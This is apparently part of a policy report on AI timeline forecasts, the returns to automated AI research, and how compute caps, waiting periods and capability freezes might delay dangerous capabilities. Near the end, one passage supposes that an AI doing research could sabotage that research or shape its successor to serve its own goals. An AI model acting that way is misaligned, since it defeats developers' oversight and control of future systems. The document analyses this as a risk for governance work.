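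The group has not settled on what went wrong, and Lifland and colleagues describe their analysis as highly preliminary. Their first candidate explanation is that coding help from AI close to the Automated Coder milestone is worth more than the model allows. If so, the filter selects simulations that reach the right multiplier because AI has excellent taste, and those simulations go on to reach SAR quickly. Real AI with less taste and more useful coding would take longer. METR found that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, which fits this explanation better than one in which AI already has the judgement of a median researcher.

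It is also possible that the model missed only slightly. The multiplier at the bottom of METR's range is about 1.2, within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. If Tadepalli is right about experiments, the true value may lie between 1.2 and 1.7. The AI Futures Project took METR's central estimate as its target, so an error in that estimate would shift the February date.

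The record of revisions still counts against the model. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier in April. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better methods and evidence had left them "somewhat more confident", with dates only slightly earlier. The November update was the third in a row towards earlier dates. Chance errors alone should lead to revisions in both directions, though three revisions are too few to prove a bias. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had also expected slower progress.

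Refitting a model after a surprise makes it match the newest number but does not test the part that failed. The range for SAR given the filter depends on the model's structure being right, and the surprise was evidence that it may be wrong. The next real test of the model will be to predict a multiplier that nobody has measured yet.

In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and a preliminary revision in July raised this to 75%. By November the multiplier was five months ahead of the same scenario. If both results are right, AI was less capable than the scenario had supposed but was already helping research more. In the breakout integral, m(x) would then be higher at a given level x than forecasters had assumed, so a regulator who used their curve to choose a benchmark score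 for the cap would have set it too high. However, the grades stop in July, and some of the discrepancy may simply be progress since then.

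## Forecasts by researchers, forecasters and surveyed groups

The forecasts of SAR in 2027 come from a small team that relied mostly on evidence from one company. Larger groups of experts give dates decades later, and several well-informed individuals give dates in between. Most of these forecasts are about a date, such as the year when AI will match the best professionals. Few pollsters have asked about intervals such as breakout time.

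### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

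The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 under the same assumption. After including the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century, an expert whose answers matched all the medians would put the overall chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 and 50% by about 2057.

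These dates are a poor guide to when AI could start improving itself, because the definition excludes private company models, however capable, and models that outperform every AI researcher but fail at some other desk job. SAR can be private and doesn't have to do other desk jobs, so the same experts might expect it much earlier.

The panel's short-term forecasts have also been too slow. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

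Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters stay accurate for years, but the evidence comes from geopolitical questions, which rarely involve a technology that speeds up its own development.

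AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics were even less accurate. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP or employment by now, so people whose forecasts about mathematics were far too late may be less wrong about when AI can do whole jobs.

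### How wording moves a date

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, their median date for AI that can do every task better or more cheaply than humans was 2047. AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast from 774 answers was a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

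A 2023 Forecasting Research Institute survey about human extinction showed a larger effect, which a critic describes in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s...* The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, and about 750,000 times lower when they filled in the blank in "1 in X". People seem to answer less consistently when they have no experience of what they are estimating, and nobody has experience of AGI.

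### Questions that ask for the interval

In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 298 researchers also estimated how likely human-level AI was to make global technology improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. Their median answer was 20% within two years of its arrival and 80% within thirty. Of 299 researchers asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, 29% thought it likely or quite likely to be right, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. These answers are now mainly of historical interest. They also concern all technology, which depends on factories and laboratories as well as software, so AI research alone could speed up sooner.

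The forecasting website Metaculus is a more direct and more recent source. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), its users estimate the time from "weakly general" AI to the first superintelligent AI.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 283 | 12 months | 42 months | 142 months |
| Mid-2025 | 320 | 8 months | 30 months | 120 months |
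| Between May and December 2026 | 357 | 8 months | 28 months | 117 months |

The median has fallen by a third since casens's question stood at 42 months, though it briefly rose back to 33 months in October 2025. The forecasters have not become more certain, as the upper quartile was 12 times the lower one in late 2024 and is now 14 times. In mid-2025, Metaculus users gave a 12% chance that the interval would last more than 50 years.

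The latest forecast probably predates the autumn evidence, because when it was made, Metaculus users also gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive before 23 September 2026. They would be unlikely to make that forecast after the date had passed.

Barnett's *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* is a similar question about the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions. The median forecast was 20 months in late 2024 and 22 months in October 2025. This interval lengthened while the previous question's shortened over the same year, so small changes in either probably mean little.

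The Metaculus forecasts also show why one can't get an interval by subtracting one median date from another. The median forecast is September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI, a harder milestone. Adding the forecast interval of 28 months to the first date puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI. The forecasts conflict partly because different people answered each question, with about 1,900 forecasting the date of general AI and 357 forecasting the interval. Even if everyone answered every question, the medians wouldn't necessarily add up.

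### Forecasters who moved their dates forward

In November 2026, several people who follow AI closely published much earlier dates than they had given before. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is closer to TED-AI than to ASI.

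Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Critics, including Ord, point out that AI is much better at settling well-defined questions than at inventing new theories. Patel replies that AI companies mostly need the first skill, since they want methods that work and don't care much about theory. He thinks many advances in AI combine ideas that already exist. He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which a friend at an AI company thinks researchers could have invented two years earlier.

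The analogy is weaker for checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but checking an idea about training AI takes an experiment that uses chips. Patel's evidence that AI already helps with research is also limited. By the end of August, the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers were using over $7,000 of coding agents a day, up from about $1,000 at the start of the summer, but usage doesn't measure how much research gets done. A more informative figure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

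AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows AI down. The estimate rests largely on METR's report, in which the central estimates of how much AI speeds up research are ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. If the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range, the argument is much weaker.

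Jurkovic's earlier post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, from around the start of 2025, gave a median date for AGI three years away. In February 2026 Jurkovic pushed the date back to the end of 2029, because in 2025 AI had progressed a little more slowly than expected and had affected the real world less. An edit to the same post on 17 November brought the date forward to about the end of 2027, only a few months before the early-2028 date for superintelligence.

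Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, if development does not slow, in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), published on 16 November. Superintelligence here means AI much better than humans at almost everything, a higher bar than Patel's. Christiano gave no median, but if the chance stayed at one in three for each later year, the cumulative chance would pass 50% in the summer of 2028, close to Jurkovic's date. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, notes that Christiano stresses how uncertain the timing is.

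The September proposal to design a pause around breakout time estimated that full RSI was one to two years away at the current pace. That estimate came before METR's report and was based partly on how much GPT-6 already helped researchers.

### Toby Ord's broad timelines

Ord's work on growth equations casts doubt on a literal singularity. In July 2026 he gave a median forecast of 2038 for what he calls transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, at a time when science and technology advance at least twice as fast as before. His 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred. He thinks "we don't know" is a better summary than any single year, and he would not rule out transformative AI arriving in nine months.

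One reason for the late median is that AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows how many abilities it still lacks. Another is that companies cannot keep raising their spending on chips at the recent rate. Ord also argues that the largest gains have come where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. An AI can attempt a million proofs and learn from the ones that work, but learning to run a café this way would require running many unprofitable cafés first.

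The autumn's mathematical results fit this last argument, because mathematics is also a field with checkable answers. They don't show that AI can manage without such checks. But a violator trying to reach full RSI needs AI that can do AI research, and may not need AI that can run a café. Ord and Patel disagree mainly about how much of AI research a computer can check.

Ord also estimates how long a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre would need to learn to work at a senior level. He thinks it might resemble a brilliant graduate who has never had a job, and could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job, because some experience takes calendar time to gain. This delay lengthens the breakout if the dangerous level is AI that can run institutions, but not if it is full RSI, which happens inside the data centre.

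A commenter on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* objected that nobody knows how to test for a milestone such as "AI could take over from humanity". People might argue for years about whether AI had passed it, as they have about AGI.

### The case that the feedback is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist who foresaw the fall in the cost of solar power and batteries, makes the fullest sceptical argument. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI is already superhuman in some narrow areas and helps to improve itself. He denies that this will cause an intelligence explosion, even if AI takes over the research completely, and estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

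Naam argues that AI research is harder than the benchmarks that forecasters extrapolate, so rising scores exaggerate how much AI helps. The scores also hide diminishing returns, because companies have kept up a steady pace only by using exponentially more resources. As ideas get harder to find, each generation of AI has to contribute more just to stop progress from slowing. Naam therefore thinks better AI may maintain the pace of progress without increasing it. In September he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

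METR's report appeared six weeks later. If Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, then AI is doing more than keeping the pace steady, at least at one company. Google DeepMind's October report of no significant speed-up and the lack of a break in OpenAI's capability scores in 2026 both support Naam. But even a large acceleration can fade, so a single doubling cannot settle Naam's central claim, which is about whether each gain in AI helps research enough to produce the next one.

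The figures from Cunningham and colleagues can be used to check Naam's estimate. If AI has sped up Anthropic's engineers fourfold, as the engineers reported, the feedback would need to strengthen by less than a factor of two to sustain itself. Naam's shortfall of five to ten times would require a total speed-up of only about 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same period. The answers of OpenAI's researchers imply about 1.3, but they were comparing the newest AI with an older model that was already useful, so the total speed-up is higher. Naam's estimate is therefore plausible if the true speed-up is small, but much too pessimistic if Anthropic's engineers are right.

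A self-improvement loop shortens a breakout even if it cannot sustain itself. If AI made progress 1.7 times as fast, the multiplier implied by METR's figures, and the speedup never grew, five years of human research would take about three. Naam himself expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

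Other sceptics doubt that companies can measure the right things. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses one such objection, from Cindy Wu. She argues that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into scores that an AI cannot cheat on, and that this requires data automated researchers may not be able to produce.

Patel answers that good scores already exist, such as pretraining loss or how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Pretraining loss is a poor example, since GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but very different abilities. Learning a new game is a better one, but it tests only one kind of learning. Patel's reply on data is better supported. He paid for a study of pretraining between 2019 and 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. Most of the data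 improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers do and which could be automated along with the rest of their work.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a sceptic argues that AGI requires originating ideas in the way people do, and that language models do not do this. AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which makes it harder to say that models only repeat what they have read. It is less clear that they have produced anything as original as a new field of mathematics.

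### Why the dates are decades apart

Some of the disagreement arises because forecasts refer to different milestones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six events that people may be forecasting, from the arrival of some ability to the death of every human. He also uses "superintelligence" loosely enough to include SAR, which he thinks has somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. A person could consistently expect SAR in 2028, AI that matches the best experts in 2030, and a commercial system that satisfies the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in the 2040s.

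The date of a poll matters too. The panel answered months before the METR report, which moved Jurkovic's median for AGI by two years. But new evidence alone is unlikely to move the panel from 2050 to 2030, because its members change their minds slowly. Over the nine months to spring 2026, they twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 while AI repeatedly beat expectations.

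Forecasters who have seen the same evidence still differ over the returns parameter, r, and the need for chips. Ege Erdil, who has argued that r is probably near or below 1, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. With r below 1, automating research gives a burst of progress that fades unless companies keep adding chips, which fits Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation. They agreed that 20% and 50% are not very far apart for deciding what to do.

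Forecasts also depend on who is asked, because people who found AI companies or devote their careers to AI risk tend to be those who already expected rapid progress. 80,000 Hours thinks company leaders have been too optimistic, but also among the most accurate about recent progress. Forecasters also influence each other. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* says their median for superintelligence was decades away after talking to sceptics and single-digit years away after talking to Kokotajlo. Several November forecasts cite the same METR report, so they do not independently confirm one another.

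### Which of these forecasts are breakout times

A forecast date can serve as a breakout time only if the cap is set at the level AI had reached when the forecast was made and the violator has a leading company's chips and staff. Under those conditions, the September proposal put the breakout time to full RSI at one to two years, which is shorter than the two to three years it says a pause should guarantee. Jurkovic's date implies a little over a year from the best AI of November 2026 to superintelligence.

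For a higher cap, the relevant forecast is the interval that starts at the cap. A forecaster may move the date of AGI two years earlier without changing the time from AGI to superintelligence. Jurkovic's two medians imply an interval of a few months. Patel expects automated AI research to produce about six years of progress in one year, as much as between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and expects AI to match the best experts in every field soon after. His forecast is faster than the median of Davidson and Houlden's simulations but well within their range.

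Metaculus's 28-month interval is longer partly because it starts from weakly general AI, which is a lower bar than AI that can automate research. None of these people was forecasting for a violator with hidden chips or for a world where a cap had held for years. The last four rows of the table give intervals, and the rest give dates or the chance of an event by a date.

| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Answer |
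|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Commercial AGI that most of the panel recognises | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | Between May and December 2026 | First general AI | November 2030 |
| Toby Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
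| Author of the breakout-time proposal | September 2026 | Full RSI | One to two years |
| Naam | September 2026 | Runaway self-improvement | No date; feedback five to ten times too weak |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 |
| Jurkovic | November 2026 | Superintelligence, with no slowdown | Early 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence, with no slowdown | About a one-in-three chance within a year |
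| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | About 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | More than 50% |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | From human-level AI to much faster technological progress | 20% within two years, 80% within thirty |
| Metaculus users | Between May and December 2026 | From weakly general AI to superintelligence | 28 months |
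| Patel | November 2026 | From automated AI research to AI as good as the best experts in every field | A little over a year |
| Jurkovic | November 2026 | From AGI to superintelligence | A few months, implied by two medians |

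## Models of legal limits and the delay each would buy

Nearly all the forecasts so far assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can. A law that slowed every company would make AI reach each level later. In late 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the delay for several kinds of limit, from a few days to about a year. These delays affect how capable an actor's AI is if it breaks away, but they are not breakout times.

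Larsen and Dean (2026) point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a limit can slow AI only by reducing something developers need, such as chips or the labour of people and AI, or by making developers use those things less efficiently. In the breakout integral, the speed of progress is v · m(x). A cap on research compute lowers v because the company can run fewer experiments. It can also lower m, because AIs that do research run on chips too. A waiting period lowers m but not v, because it keeps the newest models out of research.

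### Whether research labour can make up for missing chips

How well each limit works depends on whether better researchers can make up for missing chips, which has long been disputed. If they can, a company under a compute cap could recover much of its speed by using better AI. If they can't, a compute cap works well, but restricting which AI the researchers use achieves little.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the second view to its limit. They forecast time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, in three steps:

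1. An AI's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and so on both training compute and algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, and each gain is harder to find than the last. Steady improvement therefore requires steady growth in the compute for experiments. Research labour plays no part.
3. Training compute and algorithms both grow in proportion to the company's research compute, so the time horizon does too.

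In the model, growth in time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth in research compute. Here γ measures how strongly time horizons respond to effective compute, λ measures how much faster algorithms improve with more experiments, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons. If it stops growing, progress eventually stops, however good the AI researchers are. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption.

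In November 2025 they applied the equation to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. This test doesn't address the second step, which is the disputed one. Past growth doesn't settle the dispute either, because they get the same equation when they add human researchers to the model and let their number grow as fast as compute. The two versions differ only if labour grows much faster than compute, as it would if AI automated research.

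Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a company had a tenth of the compute and the same labour, its progress would be 2.8 times slower, and it would need 6.6 times as much labour to make up the loss. Better AI might supply that labour, but fewer chips would also mean fewer copies of the AI. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, counts being able to run more copies among the main advantages of having more chips.

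### A takeoff with a tenth of the chips

An analysis using a modified version of the AI Futures Model includes both effects. It compares a company that loses nine-tenths of its research chips partway through a takeoff with one that keeps all its chips but gets no more. The rest of the takeoff lasts about six times as long for the company that loses chips (median estimate, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times).

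The calculation treats training as one continuous run, so the company keeps the capability it has already built. When it loses the chips, capability at first grows a tenth as fast. The pace then partly recovers as better software lets each remaining chip do more, until capability is growing as fast as software efficiency.

The company now depends on better software to make up for its missing chips. By the time it reaches any given level of AI, it has used up more of the easy ideas than a company with all its chips would have done at that level. The lasting slowdown works out as

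slowdown = 10^((1 + e · r) / (1 + r))

where r is the returns parameter and e measures how strongly research effort depends on chips. If e is 0.5, losing nine-tenths of the chips cuts research effort to about a third. With r at 0.8, the takeoff lasts 6 times as long. With r at 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, it lasts only 4.1 times as long. A compute cap therefore slows progress least when software research has high returns, which is also when takeoff would be fastest.

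Most of the spread in the result comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. The value of e comes from a poll of AI researchers, who have never worked in a company where AI does all the research. The calculation also assumes that the company never has to train a model from scratch. If it did, the slowdown would be greater. *AI 2027*'s survey implied that researchers with a tenth of the chips would work only about 2.7 times slower, but that figure leaves out the smaller training runs and the loss of AI researchers.

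The same cut has a different effect in Whitfill and colleagues' model. If the company's compute keeps growing exponentially after the cut, its progress eventually follows the old path with a delay equal to the time it takes to grow compute tenfold. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. If both double every seven months, the delay is about 23 months for every milestone.

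### The AI Futures Project's estimates

| Limit | Date of estimate | Median or rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| At most 15% of compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | November 2026 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | December 2026 | About 2 months to SAR, 3.5 to 5 months to TED-AI |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | December 2026 | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
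| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | December 2026 | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The first estimate comes from Larsen and Dean and the others from Lifland, who stresses that the ranges behind the medians are wide.

### Why a compute cap buys the most

In Larsen and Dean's example of a company today, research to make AI more capable takes up 64% of the compute. Serving customers takes 19%, which includes 2% that counts towards the cap because the company uses what it learns from it to train its models. A 15% cap would therefore cut the compute that counts from 66% to 15%, a factor of 4.4. The company would move the freed compute to serving customers and safety research.

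With e at 0.5 and r at 0.8, a cut of this size slows progress by a factor of a little over three. If the intelligence explosion were six months away in January 2027, the cut would make it about a year and a half away, which matches the published estimate of a year's delay. The model in which only chips matter gives a similar delay of 15 months, which is how long compute takes to grow by a factor of 4.4 if it doubles every seven months.

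The two estimates agree only if the explosion is close. If it were two years away, a threefold slowdown would delay it by about four years, while the chips-only model would still give a delay of 15 months. Part of the difference arises because the threefold figure is based on a fixed number of chips, while the number keeps growing in the chips-only model. Since the cap is a percentage, a company that doubles its chips may also double the computing power it uses for research.

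An earlier proposal was stricter. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, whose code and outputs they would have to publish. That would leave 5% for capabilities and, by the same arithmetic, make progress about seven times slower.

A requirement to devote more compute to safety delays AI only if that compute comes from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among customers, safety research and capability research. If the extra chips for safety come from customers, AI reaches every level on the same date as before. In Gan's simulations, taking chips from customers cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule that also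 cut capability research. Delaying AI therefore reduced the risk only slightly further, but this depends on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured.

A cap also needs a definition of capability research that companies can't get around. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments, training data, training runs and the AI agents that help with them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They note that the safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but would leave the company no compute for improving safety.

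To enforce the cap, companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. On the proposal's website, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company could use 21% for research instead of 15%. It would then progress about 30% faster than it would at 15%, so the cap would be weaker but would still slow the company a great deal.

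### Waiting periods

A waiting period makes researchers work with older AI. Amodei would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it substantially.

How much delay a wait causes depends on how much AI's help grows in the meantime. If the progress multiplier doubles once a year, a model 75 days behind the newest gives researchers 87% of the newest one's multiplier. If it doubles every 75 days, the older model gives them half. The same wait therefore causes a longer delay as progress speeds up, which is why Lifland estimates that each day of waiting delays SAR by roughly a day but TED-AI by nearly two.

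A waiting period also sets a legal minimum for generation time. With a 90-day wait, AI can go through at most about four generations a year, with each helping to build the next. By Ord's argument, this minimum rules out growth to infinity by a definite date, but it doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last.

A waiting period would buy much less delay than the 15% cap because it only reduces AI's contribution to research, which is still limited. If METR's figures imply a multiplier of 1.7, even a complete ban on AI in research would slow today's progress by only about 40%. Tadepalli, who credits much of Anthropic's acceleration to extra chips for research, puts AI's share below half. If so, the multiplier is below about 1.4 and a ban would slow progress by less than 30%. The 15% cap would slow progress by about two-thirds. Tadepalli concludes that regulators should restrict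 research compute.

In the chips-only model, a waiting period has no effect. Few people hold a view that extreme, but there is dispute over how much progress depends on chips and how much on labour, so the delays from a compute cap and a waiting period are both uncertain. The more progress depends on chips, the longer the delay from a compute cap and the shorter the delay from a waiting period.

Lifland calls the assumptions behind his estimate generous. In his simulations, the rule applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei's covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid Amodei's rule by improving its AI in many steps, each too small to count as significant.

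A design in annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, closes most of this gap. The wait would apply as soon as any saved version of a model was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so several small improvements could together trigger it. To start the wait, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights. During the wait, employees could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems, such as those in large groups of AI agents, take longer to find.

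Under this design, the company could keep training the model while it waited. Blocking further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. They would also build up unused algorithmic improvements, so progress could jump when training resumed.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that regulators would have to monitor chips to enforce a waiting period too. Otherwise a company could follow the rule on the computers that auditors watch and use its newest model on the rest.

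### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. A commenter on the post points out that Anthropic also committed to an experimental 14-day waiting period and is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

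In Lifland's modelling, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens after such a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate and the company stays six weeks behind. In the other, the company catches up to where it would have been. The truth lies between them, and Lifland's estimate is close to a full recovery, with only about 5% to 7% of the six weeks permanently lost.

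A company can recover most of the time because the rest of AI development continues while pretraining waits. Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments, improve existing models with reinforcement learning and use those models to help with their work. When the run begins in January, it can include what they have learned in the meantime. A 14-day wait is shorter than six weeks, but it would delay every new model's help with research if Anthropic repeated it throughout takeoff. If the experiment ended early, the delay would be shorter than the two to four weeks Lifland estimates.

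Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could matter that much to Anthropic's position in the race and still hardly change when AI becomes dangerous. One company's delay is also weak evidence about the effect of a law, because Anthropic's rivals could keep training during those six weeks, which a law could forbid.

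### Freezing the AI that researchers may use

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish a waiting period from a freeze. Under a freeze, regulators choose a capability level, and companies may not use any AI above it for AI research. They can still build more capable models and, depending on the rule, sell them. Under a waiting period the AI that researchers use keeps improving, only later than it otherwise would. A freeze holds it at the same level until regulators raise the limit.

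In the breakout integral, a freeze keeps m constant. The worked example from the growth equations shows how a freeze compares with a compute cap. In that example, the dangerous level is 10, humans alone advance one unit a year, and m doubles every two units. AI is at level 2, where m is 2. One government freezes research AI at that level. Another lets researchers use any AI they like but imposes a compute cap that slows all progress to a third of its speed.

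| Years after the limit starts | AI level with no limit | With a freeze at level 2 | With a threefold slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | Past 10 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Past 10 | 8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | Past 10 | 10 | 9.4 |

Under either limit, AI reaches the dangerous level about four years after the limit starts, compared with 1.35 years without one. The freeze changes nothing on the first day, since researchers keep the AI they already have. The compute cap slows progress at once and keeps AI at a lower level than the freeze does for almost the whole four years. But the feedback continues under the cap, and more than half of the advance comes in roughly the last fourteen months. Under the freeze, AI advances by the same amount each year. If the dangerous level were 12 instead of 10, AI would take another year to reach it under the freeze, but less than two more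 months under the cap.

With both limits, the example takes 12 years. elifland and romeo prefer combining them if politics allows, to get the immediate slowdown of the cap and the longer-term benefits of a freeze or waiting period. They rate a compute cap alone as similar to or slightly better than a freeze or waiting period alone, but say they may change their minds and would support whichever is more feasible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather restrict companies' internal use of new models than cap their research compute, mainly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

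The example makes the freeze look more effective than it would be, because a company with more chips could run more copies of its permitted AI, and m would still rise somewhat. A freeze, like any limit on capability, also needs a test that detects ability at AI research specifically.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues proposed a moving limit in August, under which researchers could not use an AI for research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. They argue that this would slow progress and also delay when the AI doing the research becomes capable enough to sabotage it or to shape the next model to serve its own goals.

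### Limits that depend on safety

Amodei supports waiting periods, but for pacing the frontier more broadly he prefers a safety-based rule to a compute cap. The rule would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until safety and security had improved to match. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he had argued for slowing capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The rule is meant to slow companies only when that work falls behind. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

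OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested a similar approach. According to Kaplan, companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that limits based on loss have drawbacks. For example, a company could greatly improve its AI through reinforcement learning without approaching the limit.

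Nobody can calculate the delay from such a rule in advance, because the delay depends on how fast safety research advances and how strictly someone judges the results. If safety research keeps up, the rule delays nothing. If researchers cannot solve a problem, the rule could hold AI at the same level for years, a far longer delay than a 15% cap would cause.

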